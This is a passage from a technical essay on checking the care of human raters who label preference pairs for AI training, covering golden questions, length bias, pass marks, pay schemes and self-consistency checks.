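A better test of effort would compare everyone who saw real golden questions with everyone who saw instructed ones, because most other differences between raters should then even out. The first group scored 88.5 percent on the ordinary items if 30 of its 45 raters passed, or 84.8 percent if only 15 did. The second group scored 88.1 percent if 31 of its 45 raters passed. These figures are not evidence that the better-hidden questions made people read more.

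### Certain answers that are too obvious

A question that everyone can answer may catch only people who barely look. In the coin-flip model this isn't a problem, because a rater either judges an item carefully or guesses. But Liu and colleagues describe a second model, in which a careless rater perceives every difference less sharply:

$$P(\text{picks the better response}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\Delta}}$$

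Here Δ is the gap between the true scores of the two responses, and θ runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a gap of about 9.2 points. The table compares an item with this gap to an ordinary one on which careful raters choose the better response 90 percent of the time.

| Care θ | Right on a golden question with a gap of 9.2 | Right on the ordinary item |
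|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 61% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

A rater with θ = 0.5 almost always passes the golden questions but makes 2.5 times as many mistakes as a careful rater on the ordinary item. In this model, the best item for detecting a small drop from full care is one that careful raters get right about 92 percent of the time. If the gap is wider, the answer is still obvious to a less attentive rater.

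The first model is more accurate if careless raters skip items, and the second if they skim them. Questions with the most certain answers will catch raters who skip but miss many who skim.

A few obvious questions are worth including because they expose raters who click at random, whose labels are worthless, with very little risk of flagging careful raters. But buyers who use only obvious questions will overestimate the work of everyone who skims.

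The answer to a golden question can be certain without being obvious. Suppose two responses explain equally well how to take a medicine, but one states ten times the right dose in its fourth sentence. Anyone who knows the dose, or has it in the prompt, will choose the other response after reading both, but someone who reads only the opening lines has to guess. Programmatic gold can supply such questions, because the planted error is recorded when the question is generated. Beck and colleagues planted errors of this kind by swapping digits in emissions figures, and most raters caught them.

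A reward model may not select these questions, though, because it may give both responses similar scores. Ranking by certainty favours pairs whose first lines already differ in tone or intent, as in Liu and colleagues' golden questions. The safer reply about endangered species opens by saying that no efficient and legal way exists, and the safer reply about the ex opens by calling the plan "a nasty strategy". A rater could pass both questions by reading only the first sentence of each response.

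If the program makes a golden question by copying a response and changing one number, the two responses will look almost identical, and raters will soon learn that such pairs are tests. The program can avoid this by starting with two separately written responses and putting the error in one of them.

### Habits of the reward model

When a reward model selects the golden questions and supplies the answers, raters who share its biases have an advantage. For example, AI judges are known to favour longer responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes this partly to longer responses containing more information, and finds that correcting scores for length reduces the bias considerably. If a reward model has the same bias, the pairs it ranks with the most confidence will tend to be those where the better response is also longer, because quality and length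 both raise the score.

Expert review only partly corrects the bias that comes from selecting golden questions with a reward model. Experts can remove a pair whose answer is wrong, but they never see the pairs that the model left out. Some of those may be obvious to any careful person, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one that the model rated about equally. The remaining pairs can all have correct answers and still reward a bad habit, such as picking the longer answer. Using several reward models helps if their biases differ, and questions written by people can fill some of the gaps.

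Automatic selection can also favour shorter answers. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines methods that select the training examples with the most influence on a model. For two of these methods, the smaller the share of human preference pairs they kept, the more often the preferred response was the shorter one. Neither method selects by certainty, so a reward model may well behave differently. But the result shows that a selection rule can change the mix of lengths without anyone intending it, and a requester can discover this only by counting how often the shorter response is preferred.

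### The rater who always picks the longer response

How well a rater can pick the preferred response by comparing lengths depends heavily on the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, also found a slight preference for longer answers, a little stronger in humans than in AI judges. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. In medical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning responses were systematically longer without necessarily being safer.

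The most extreme case is *JudgmentBench* (2026), which uses pairs of outputs built so that one is better than the other. The longer output was better in 99.3 percent of comparisons, but human judges picked the better output only 66.9 percent of the time. Always choosing the longer output would have been far more accurate than the human judges were.

Some of the judges chose the better output in a set of pairs about 70 percent of the time, then later saw the same pairs rewritten with the lengths reversed. The results suggest that they would have chosen the better output 57 percent of the time if length gave no hint, though the margin of error is wide and the rewriting may also have changed the outputs' quality.

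If the longer response is right on a share s of golden questions, a rater who always picks the longer one scores s. The requester, using the coin-flip model, then estimates that rater's commitment level as 2s − 1. The last column below assumes ten golden questions and a pass mark of eight.

| Golden questions where the longer response is right | Estimated η for a rater who reads nothing | Chance of passing |
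|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 93% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 68% |
| 50%, drawn at random for each rater | 0 | 5% |
| Exactly five of the ten for every rater | 0 | None |

The last two rows differ because of luck. When a program draws ten questions at random from a balanced pool, some raters will get eight or more on which the longer response is right. Giving every rater five questions on which the longer response is right and five on which it is wrong prevents this.

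Balancing also works for raters who take the shortcut only some of the time. Suppose a rater judges a share η of items carefully, picks the longer response on a share λ (lambda), and flips a coin on the rest. The chances of a right answer are

$$\frac{1+\eta+\lambda}{2} \text{ when the longer response is right}, \qquad \frac{1+\eta-\lambda}{2} \text{ when the shorter one is}$$

The average of the two is (1 + η)/2, the same as for a rater who never uses the shortcut, so a balanced set gives the correct η. Their difference is λ, so the requester can also see how often the rater relies on length.

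A rater who reads 40 percent of the items and picks the longer response on the rest gets every golden question right when the longer response is correct, but only 40 percent right when the shorter one is. If the longer response is correct on 80 percent of the golden questions, the rater scores 88 percent overall and the requester estimates η at 0.76. If the longer response is correct on half of them, the rater scores 70 percent and the requester gets the correct estimate, 0.4.

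To balance a set by response length, the requester waits until the experts have finished, then counts the candidates in which the longer response is right and those in which it isn't. If the longer response is right in 240 of 300 candidates, the requester can keep the other 60 and pick 60 of the 240 at random. This leaves 120 questions, less than half the pool, so raters see repeats sooner. The requester can make up some of the difference by writing more questions with a long wrong answer. The easiest way is to pad a wrong answer, but raters may learn to spot the padding.

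A set of golden questions balanced for length will differ from ordinary work, where longer responses are usually better. Le and colleagues found the same tension between balancing their labels and matching ordinary work. Keeping the golden questions hidden makes this less of a problem, because raters can't learn the unusual mix from feedback.

Raters can also use shortcuts other than length. In the two golden questions from Liu and colleagues' experiment, the right response is slightly shorter in one pair and longer in the other, and it appears once on each side. A rater who always chose the longer response or always clicked left would get only one right. But in both pairs the right response discourages the user, so a rater who looked only for disapproval would earn the bonus. A safety set needs some pairs in which one response opens with a warning and then gives dangerous instructions anyway,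 while the other is harmless.

Full balance gets harder with each added feature. Length, side and an opening warning give eight combinations, and the requester can keep only as many questions of each combination as there are of the rarest one. A program can balance the sides by swapping the two responses, which leaves four combinations to find. If the rarest of these has ten candidates, the balanced pool has 40 questions, even if the reward model supplied hundreds.

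## How many golden questions, and how to tie pay to them

Under the coin-flip model, 40 golden questions are enough to catch a rater who ignores half of the work, but not one who ignores a fifth of it. A rater with η = 0.5 gets 75 percent of clear two-option items right, so they get two out of two right 56 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). On a ten-question test that allows one mistake, they have a 24 percent chance of passing, which combines a 5.6 percent chance of getting all ten right and an 18.8 percent chance of missing exactly one, which can be any of the ten.

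### What a pass mark can detect

The table gives the chance of passing four tests. The last column is for a careful rater who gets 3 percent of clear items wrong.

| Pass mark | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.8 | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 25% | 56% | 81% | 94% |
| 9 out of 10 | 1% | 24% | 74% | 97% |
| 36 out of 40 | Almost never | 1.6% | 63% | 99% |
| 94 out of 100 | Almost never | Almost never | 12% | 97% |

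The shortest test is the worst at both rewarding careful raters and denying careless ones the bonus. It allows no mistakes, so 6 percent of careful raters lose their bonus, while more than half of the raters with η = 0.5 still collect it. Liu, Cai and colleagues based the bonus on two golden questions in their experiment with 90 raters. Longer tests can allow a few mistakes and still be harder for careless raters to pass. If no mistakes were allowed, only 30 percent of these careful raters would pass a 40-question test.

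The pass mark matters as much as the length of the test. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on writing image captions in a chosen style, reports that workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower had to get at least 70 percent of the golden questions right. On a two-option task, 70 percent corresponds to η = 0.4. A rater with η = 0.5 averages 75 percent, so a longer test makes that rater more likely to pass. With four options, the same mark corresponds to η = 0.6, because blind guesses are right less often.

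The caption researchers wrote the first golden questions by hand, then fixed or dropped the ones that workers consistently got wrong. Later they added ordinary items on which all three workers had agreed to the set of golden questions. They needed more because CrowdFlower never showed a worker the same golden question twice, so the number of golden questions limited how much work each person could do.

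Some requesters want an estimate of η and not just a pass or a fail. If q is the rater's chance of getting a clear item right, the standard error of the estimate from n golden questions is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For a rater with η = 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.27 with ten questions and 0.14 with 40. Halving it always takes four times as many questions. The size of the job doesn't enter the formula, so 40 golden questions show as much about someone who labels 20,000 items as about someone who labels 200, as long as their care stays the same.

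### The square-root rule

The best-known rule of thumb is to set the number of golden questions at about the square root of the number of items each person answers. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) recommend this in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, where they call golden questions "control items".

They studied people who estimate quantities, such as the price of a toaster. In their simplest model, each person has a constant bias, such as always guessing too low, plus some random noise. The requester measures the bias on the control items, subtracts it from the person's other answers, and averages the corrected answers of several people. If r people answer each ordinary item, k is the number of control items per person, and σ² is the variance of the noise, the average squared error is

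$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

More control items shrink the second factor but leave fewer answers for ordinary items. If each person answers ℓ items, k of which are controls, only ℓ − k are ordinary, and r shrinks in proportion. The best balance is at k ≈ √ℓ.

For ℓ = 100, the exact optimum is nine control items. Using one or 50 would raise the error by about two thirds, but using five or 20 would raise it by less than 8 percent, so a requester doesn't need to use exactly nine. If people differ in how noisy they are instead of in their bias, the rule becomes √(2ℓ). If they differ in both, it becomes √(3ℓ). For a job of 1,000 items, the three versions give 31, 43 and 52 control items.

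Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested the rule on two real datasets. In one, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, and in the other, 386 people forecast the point differences of 245 American football games. The simplest version of the rule predicted the best number of control items well for the football games. For the prices, it predicted somewhat too few, but using that number barely increased the error.

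The rule's assumptions fit preference comparisons poorly. It requires several answers per item, and it uses the control items to correct people's answers, not to set their pay. A requester who knows that a student guesses 10 percent low can correct the guess. Knowing that a rater flips a coin on half the items doesn't help in the same way, because the requester can't tell which half. The rule also assumes that people don't change their effort because they are being scored.

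Requesters can use fewer control items if they also score raters by their agreement with each other. In the simplest model, at least, the best number per rater is then about ℓ, the number of items each rater answers, divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items in the project. If each rater answers 1,000 of 10,000 items, that is about ten. But when Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased raters and analysed their answers as if they were unbiased, the best number of control items rose to almost half of each rater's work, and the results were still worse than scoring raters on control items alone. Raters who all favour longer responses could cause the same problem, because their shared bias would make them agree.

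Golden questions can also help a requester decide whom to hire. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers who each answered ten control questions before the requester picked a team to label 1,000 items. The best method was to mark workers down when their scores were uncertain. With this method, the requester hired fewer than ten people and got better labels than by spending the entire budget on the top scorers. With only ten questions each, some of the top scorers were probably lucky.

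### The price of 1,000 items

Suppose a rater earns 50 cents per item for a job of 1,000 items, including golden questions. The buyer pays $500 and gets fewer useful labels as the number of golden questions increases.

| Golden questions | Pay for answering them | Cost of each ordinary label | Standard error for a rater with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.00 | 50.5¢ | 0.27 |
| 31 (square-root rule) | $15.50 | 51.6¢ | 0.16 |
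| 52 (rule for bias and noise) | $26.00 | 52.7¢ | 0.12 |
| 100 | $50.00 | 55.6¢ | 0.09 |
| 200 (one item in five, as in the search experiment by Le and colleagues) | $100.00 | 62.5¢ | 0.06 |

Going from ten questions to 52 costs $21 and cuts the uncertainty by more than half. Going from 100 to 200 costs another $50 and reduces it much less. A rater with η = 0.5 would waste about $250 of the $500, so even 100 questions are worth the money if they prevent one such case in five. For a job of this size, 30 to 100 questions looks sensible, in line with the few tens to a hundred that Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest.

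Having an expert approve golden questions often costs more than paying a rater to answer them. If an expert earning $60 an hour takes three minutes to approve each question, 52 questions cost $156. Using the same questions for 50 raters brings that down to about $3 per rater, but raters can more easily share a question that 50 people have seen.

### When raters choose how hard to try

The pass rates above apply when η is a fixed trait. But a rater who knows that a bonus depends on a test can choose η with the test in mind, which changes the statistics.

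Suppose a requester pays the bonus to anyone whose golden score implies an η of at least 0.8, which means 90 percent right. With 20 golden questions, luck affects the score so much that a rater who wants the bonus has to aim well above 0.8. With 1,000, the score closely matches the rater's actual care, so someone slightly above 0.8 will almost certainly pass. If the requester keeps adding golden questions without changing the pass mark, effort therefore falls towards the mark.

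The table shows this for an invented case. Full care takes effort that the rater values as much as the bonus, and partial care takes proportionally less. A bell curve approximates the distribution of golden scores. The last column shows what would happen if the rater kept the level of care from the first row.

| Golden questions | η the rater chooses | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if η stayed at 0.92 |
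|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 400 | 0.87 | 1.1% | 0.005% |
| 1,600 | 0.84 | 0.5% | Practically zero |

If a rater's care doesn't change, the chance of failing falls exponentially as the test gets longer. But if the rater adjusts their care, quadrupling the number of questions cuts that chance by only a little more than half.

Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that this slow decline is general. In the simplest version of their argument, each golden question gives a score with a standard deviation of 1, the rater's care θ is the average score, and the pass mark is τ. Write x = √n(θ − τ) for the rater's safety margin, measured in standard errors. A little more care raises the expected bonus W at the rate

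$$W\sqrt{n}\,\phi(x), \qquad \phi(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2}$$

The rater adds care until this gain equals the cost of a little more effort.

1. As n grows, √n grows too, so φ(x) has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n to keep the two sides equal.
2. Because φ falls off so steeply, x only has to grow like √(log n) for this to happen.
3. The margin θ − τ is x/√n, so it shrinks like √(log n / n), and the rater's care approaches the pass mark.
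4. The chance of failing is roughly φ(x)/x, which shrinks like

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

A requester can respond by moving the pass mark, and the theorem assumes that they do. To get η = 0.9 from the rater in the table, they would set the mark at about 0.78 with 100 golden questions and about 0.83 with 400. The chance of failing then declines at the same slow rate, but label quality stays where the requester wants it. Setting the mark at 0.9 would be a mistake with a short test, because a rater at 0.9 would miss the bonus about half the time.

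### A step or a slope

A bonus for reaching a pass mark makes pay jump at a single score. A company can instead pay in proportion to accuracy on the golden questions, so that every right answer earns a little more. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal in which the company can directly observe how careful the rater is and pays exactly enough for that care.

Real payment rules fall short of this ideal because golden scores involve luck and raters dislike risky wages. The company has to make up for the risk with higher average pay, and the extra amount is roughly proportional to the variance of the pay. With a step bonus and n golden questions, the shortfall is of order 1/√(n log n), the same rate as the chance of failing. With proportional pay, luck averages out over the questions and the shortfall is of order 1/n. Going from 100 to 400 golden questions would cut the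 shortfall by a factor of about 2.3 under a step bonus and 4 under proportional pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n. These rates are for long tests, so they don't show which rule is better with 20 questions.

An example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that care costs a rater effort worth 10η² dollars, that the rater could earn $10 elsewhere, and that the company wants η = 0.9 and uses 100 golden questions. For a rater who simply weighs average pay against effort, either of these rules makes 0.9 the best choice:

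- **Proportional pay:** $1.90 for getting 50 questions right, plus 36 cents for each further right answer.
- **Step bonus:** $7.60, plus $10.80 for getting at least 91 right.

Proportional pay and the step bonus both give a rater with η = 0.9 an average of $18.10. But the standard deviation is $0.78 under proportional pay and $1.79 under the step bonus, because the step bonus leaves about 3 percent of such raters without the whole $10.80 through bad luck.

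In return, the step bonus gives the company tighter control over effort, as Liu, Cai and colleagues point out. The company in the example had to guess how burdensome the rater finds careful work. The next table shows the η that raters would choose if the guess were wrong, assuming they take the job.

| How costly the rater finds care | η under proportional pay | η under the step bonus |
|---|---|---|
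| Half as costly as the company thinks | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| As costly as the company thinks | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A fifth more costly | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Twice as costly | 0.45 | 0 |

The step bonus keeps most of these raters close to 0.9. The last rater finds the bonus not worth the effort and gives up entirely, but still does some careful work under proportional pay. A company that screens its raters before hiring would probably prefer the step bonus. One that doesn't screen might do better with proportional pay, or with two or three smaller steps.

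The theory assumes that raters dislike risk and can vary their effort smoothly. If they cared only about average pay, proportional pay could reach the ideal with a single golden question. If they could choose only among a few fixed levels of care, they couldn't relax just a little, and the shortfall of a step bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of golden questions, as Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii showed in 2023. Smooth variation seems more realistic, since a rater can always skim one more item per hour.

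The theory's weakest assumption is that raters can't recognise the golden questions. A rater who recognises all of them can answer them correctly, click at random on the other 900 items, and still collect the full $19.90 under proportional pay, or $18.40 with the step bonus.

### Double or nothing

Both of these rules also pay people for lucky guesses. Shah and Zhou (2015), in *Double or Nothing*, propose a rule for tasks where raters can answer "I'm not sure". The requester picks a confidence threshold T and wants raters to answer only when they think they are more likely than T to be right. The pay starts low and changes with each golden question:

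- A right answer multiplies it by 1/T.
- "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged.
- A wrong answer reduces it to zero, and it stays there.

With three golden questions, a threshold T of one half and a maximum of 80 cents, the pay starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. If a rater believes an answer has probability p of being right, giving it multiplies their expected pay by p/T, so answering is worthwhile only when p is greater than T. Because raters don't know which questions are golden, they have to apply this rule to every question.

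Shah and Zhou also prove that this is the only rule that gives raters the right incentive to skip questions and pays nothing to someone who gets every attempted golden question wrong. The result is surprising because requiring zero pay when every answer is wrong sounds much weaker than wiping out the pay after one mistake.

People who click at random earn little under this rule. On two-option questions, they earn on average the maximum divided by 2^G, where G is the number of golden questions. With three golden questions and a maximum of 80 cents, that is 10 cents. If the requester instead added up a reward for each right answer, they would average 40 cents however many golden questions there were.

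In MTurk experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, Shah and Zhou found that error rates fell, often by half or more, for the same money or less. Some of the gain presumably comes from the skip button, which lets workers skip the questions they are least sure about.

For preference comparisons, the rule punishes honest slips very heavily as the test gets longer. A careful rater who answers every question and is right 97 percent of the time keeps their pay 91 percent of the time with three golden questions, but only 74 percent with ten and 30 percent with 40. Shah and Zhou assume for their main results that raters maximise average pay, but someone who loses an afternoon's wages to one misclick may not come back.

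The skip option also causes a problem if every golden question has an obvious answer. Close calls then never affect pay, so a rater can skip all of them without losing money. The company would get labels only for comparisons that a reward model could probably have judged without help.

### Showing raters their mistakes

Hettiachchi and colleagues showed in face-labelling experiments that visible gold can improve raters' work as well as measure it. They used 140 photographs, ten for each number of faces from one to 14, and recruited from a pool of more than 8,000 MTurk workers who had already qualified to draw boxes. Each method had its own group of workers, and the group with no special measures had 24.

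The score for each face was the area where the worker's box overlapped the correct one, as a percentage of the area the two covered together. A missed face scored zero.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No special measures | 73.7 |
| Visible gold at regular intervals | 75.5 |
| Smaller tasks, after other workers had marked the faces | 71.7 |
| Smaller tasks, with the faces marked from the answer key | 67.5 |
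| Higher pay for photographs with more faces | 69.1 |
| Low base pay, plus a bonus for each correct box | 59.5 |
| Workers adding to each other's boxes | 55.6 |

The smaller tasks with faces marked by other workers did statistically about as well as no special measures. The other methods, except visible gold, did clearly worse.

The bonus did poorly, even though a bonus for each correct box is close to the proportional pay that the theory of payment favours. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers didn't want to label a dozen faces for a few guaranteed cents and the promise of a bonus. In the mathematical model, raters trust that they will get any bonus they earn. A company that wants to use proportional pay should probably keep the guaranteed part reasonably high, or build up a record of paying bonuses first.

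In a second round, Hettiachchi and colleagues varied the timing of the golden questions. Asking them all at the start scored 75.5, the same as asking them at regular intervals. A third schedule scored 75.7. It followed the Fibonacci sequence up to position 50 (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), then used one golden question in every 20 tasks. The differences are tiny, but quality declined over time when all the golden questions came first, and held steady with the other two schedules. The Fibonacci schedule would also use fewer golden questions in a job of 1,000 items, about 55 compared with about 200 for the regular schedule.

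These groups received a warning that low scores would exclude them from future tasks. Another group got regular golden questions and, instead of the warning, a bonus for staying above a threshold. It scored 74.7. The difference between the warning and the bonus was small enough to be due to chance.

The final version used the Fibonacci schedule and added a banner that showed workers their running accuracy and which of several tiers they were in, with bonuses for the higher tiers. A worker who failed a golden question got another one immediately, and three failures in a row led to a block if the worker's average was also low enough. This version scored 79.3, which is 5.6 points above the group with no special measures and 3.6 points above the plain Fibonacci schedule. Most of the improvement came on photographs with many faces. Workers also took slightly less time per task than those with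 no special measures (168 seconds compared with 183).

Hettiachchi and colleagues added all the features at once, so it is hard to tell which one produced the gain. Some of it may also come from a change in who did the work, because many workers in the visible gold groups left after a few tasks and the final version could also block people. A buyer might be happy with the gain either way, but a change in who did the work would not mean that anyone learned to draw better boxes. The statistical tests also treat each photograph as a separate observation, though a few dozen workers probably produced most of the observations. The 1.8-point gain from plain visible gold could therefore depend on a handful of people. The larger gain from the final version is more convincing.

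Feedback on golden questions can reveal which questions are golden. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers can flag a golden photograph, and that browser plug-ins may let others spot it in advance. With faces, this exposes only the flagged photograph, because golden photographs look like all the others. Golden comparisons chosen because their answers are certain tend to resemble each other, so exposing one can help workers recognize the rest.

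Feedback also works badly with a single step bonus. If a rater needs 91 right answers out of 100, they know they have lost the bonus once they see their tenth mistake, and they have no financial reason to read the remaining items. If the golden questions stay hidden, the rater can't tell whether the bonus is lost. Proportional pay also avoids the problem, as does a bonus that restarts with each batch.

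But raters are also worse off when requesters keep everything secret. If golden questions are visible, raters can learn what the requester wants and object when the answer key is wrong. *SemStyle*, the caption study, mentions workers who successfully challenged golden answers. A rater who fails a hidden question because the answer key is wrong loses money and never finds out why.

A requester can get most of both benefits by keeping two pools of golden questions. The first pool is visible and used to train new raters, who see these questions often at first and less often later, with no effect on their pay. The second pool is hidden and determines the bonus. After each batch, the requester can show raters the hidden questions they missed and let them dispute the answers before the bonus is paid. The requester then has to retire those questions for all raters, but at $3 each, that is a modest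 cost for finding errors in the answer key.

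## Checking raters when there is no right answer

Golden questions cannot check raters on contested comparisons, because they need an answer that careful people agree on. In an example from Liu, Wang and colleagues, the prompt asks for tips on getting the most out of a seminar. Response 1 is a numbered list of seven tips, such as reading the material in advance and following up with the speaker. Response 2 gives much the same advice in a paragraph, and also suggests sitting near the front and asking for business cards. A person might choose Response 1 because they like lists, or Response 2 because they want concrete suggestions.

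Suppose careful raters split evenly on this pair. An expert who prefers Response 2 will disagree with half of them, and also with half of the raters who flip a coin, so whether a rater agrees with the expert is no evidence of whether that rater was careful.

Differences between groups of raters can be just as hard to interpret. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday prompts. Three reflected different values, and the fourth was a default answer from Meta's language model Llama. People in the United States chose the default answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in India. The two groups may have different tastes, but more careless answering in India would also lower its figure, because someone clicking at random would choose the default 25 percent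 of the time. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

### How many labels an expert would have to inspect

The usual way to check a rater without golden questions is to have an expert judge some of the same items and count how often the two agree. If a share p of careful people favour one response, and the expert picks that response with probability e, the chance of agreement is

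$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)\left(e-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If a careful rater and the expert each independently pick the popular response 90 percent of the time, they agree 82 percent of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert half the time. If both pick the popular response 60 percent of the time, the careful rater's agreement falls to 52 percent. If the careful rater picks it 60 percent of the time but the expert only 20 percent, they agree 44 percent of the time, which is less often than the coin flipper and the expert do.

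Liu and colleagues calculate the fewest labels that an expert would need to inspect to tell two raters apart, one with a high commitment level and one with a lower one. The expert can make two mistakes, passing the careless rater or failing the careful one. If E is the sum of the chances of these mistakes, then for n inspected labels

$$E \ge \frac{1}{2}e^{-nD}$$

where D measures how different the two raters' labels are on an average item. The table applies this formula to a rater with η = 1 and another with η = 0.8, in batches where every pair is equally contested.

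| Careful people who favour the same response | Fewest labels that could bring E down to 10% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10 |
| 90% | 55 |
| 75% | About 250 |
| 60% | About 1,940 |

Real datasets mix clear and contested pairs. Liu and colleagues analysed four of them and found that three would require inspecting roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater to reduce the errors to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, would require far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check of 500 labels would mean redoing half the work.

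The calculation assumes that the expert knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response, an advantage over a real expert, who has only their own opinion. But it may exaggerate how contested the pairs are, because Liu and colleagues took the shares from reward models and quality scores, not from polls. A reward model that can't tell which response is better gives both a probability near 50 percent, even if every careful person would choose the same one. If people agree more than estimated, an expert could manage with fewer labels.

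### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose checking raters with repeated items, as survey researchers do. In this self-consistency check, a rater sees the same comparison twice and passes by giving the same answer both times, so unusual taste doesn't count against them.

In their model, the two answers to an item that the rater ignores are coin flips, which match half the time. On an item that the rater judges carefully, the answers match unless the rater wavers. The symbol δ (delta) stands for the share of these items on which a careful rater in effect picks at random the second time, so they contradict themselves on δ/2 of them. The chance that two answers agree is therefore

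$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Suppose δ is 0.1. A rater who judges everything carefully gives the same answer both times on 95 percent of repeated items, a rater with η = 0.5 does so on 72.5 percent, and a rater who flips a coin does so on 50 percent. If a rater repeats 40 items and gives the same answer on 29 of them, the formula gives η = 0.5. The standard error is about 0.16, slightly larger than the 0.14 from 40 golden questions, but repeated items don't require anyone to decide which answers are right.

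Checking a rater's self-consistency gives more information per item than an expert's inspection when 1 − δ is larger than the average of 4(p − ½)(e − ½). If careful people favour one response 75 percent of the time and the expert favours it equally often, that average is 0.25, so repeating items is better unless δ is above 0.75. At 75 percent, for a rater with η = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the expert would need to inspect about 16 times as many labels as there are repeated items to get an equally precise estimate. At 99 percent, the expert's inspection is better unless δ is below about 0.04, but those pairs are clear enough that golden questions would work too.

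The advantage depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues use 0.02 in their main simulations of bonus schemes and try values up to 0.2. A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that δ can be much higher. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response 68 percent of the time. If they judged every item carefully, δ was 0.64, but if careful people always repeat their choices, η was only 0.36. The repeats can't show which is closer to the truth, because the formula contains only the product η(1 − δ).

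The 68 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points. The people could also answer "about the same", which may have lowered the agreement. Still, they were so inconsistent on pairs where they had called one response only slightly better that the researchers left those pairs out of later tests. This makes self-consistency checks less reliable where an expert is least useful, because careful people seem to waver most on close calls. A requester can estimate δ by having a few closely supervised raters repeat the same items, and can choose mostly items where raters report a strong preference.

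The formula also assumes that a rater who judges an item carefully the first time does so again the second time. If lapses instead occur independently each time, a rater with η = 0.5 judges an item carefully on both occasions only a quarter of the time, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.25. A rater with η = 0.8 gets an estimate of 0.64. The ranking of raters stays the same, but a pass mark based on the formula would be too strict.

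### Consistent raters who don't read

Some raters can pass a self-consistency check without reading. The table shows how often several kinds of rater would choose the same response twice, depending on whether the requester swaps the order of the two responses the second time.

| Rater | Same order | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every item carefully, with δ = 0.1 | 95% | 95% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |
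| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin, then remembers which side they clicked | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin, then remembers which response they chose | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% |

Swapping the responses exposes raters who always click left and helps with those who do so only some of the time. A rater who judges 60 percent of items carefully and clicks left on the rest might be consistent on 97 percent of repeats in the same order and 57 percent of swapped ones. The 40-point difference is the share of items on which the rater clicks left. If the requester swaps exactly half of the repeats, the average is 77 percent, which gives the correct η of 0.6.

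Swapping doesn't expose a rater who remembers which response they chose. A long gap between the two showings makes remembering harder for a person, but not for a script that records every answer.

Repeating a comparison won't catch a rater who always picks the longer response, even if the requester swaps the order of the responses or waits a long time before repeating it. A bonus for consistency would even pay this rater more than a careful one, who sometimes changes their mind. Golden questions would catch this rater if the longer response were correct only about half the time, so a requester has good reason to use both repeated comparisons and golden questions.

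### Evidence that the rater read the responses

A requester can also add a question with a checkable answer to a task that is otherwise a matter of opinion. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) tried this in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, where they paid MTurk workers to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles. In their first experiment, more than half of the responses looked bad. Before rating an article in the second experiment, workers had to answer verifiable questions about it, such as how many references and images it had. The number of meaningless, incorrect or copied comments fell from 102 to seven, and the workers' ratings correlated at 0.66 with those of Wikipedia administrators.

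Workers could probably see that the researchers would check some answers, and they had to go through the article anyway to find those answers. Some of the improvement may also have come from careless workers avoiding a longer task, since the two versions ran as separate experiments.

For the seminar pair, the requester could ask which response mentions business cards. Raters can answer this equally easily whether they prefer the numbered list or the paragraph, so the question doesn't penalize either preference. Like other comprehension questions, it works best when it comes without warning, after the rater has chosen and the responses are no longer on the screen.

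Response times don't depend on taste either. The two seminar responses total about 210 words, which take most people close to a minute to read, so a rater who chooses after five seconds can't have read both. Taking two minutes doesn't prove that a rater read them, though. The rater may have been looking at another screen, or may have known that the requester was timing them and waited before clicking.

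### Finding careless people from their answers alone

If careful people's answers follow patterns, a program can look for people whose answers don't. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) tested this approach on nine surveys whose published data still included the careless respondents. The programs learned the patterns from everyone's answers, without data on who had failed an attention check, and then ranked people by how badly their answers fitted those patterns.

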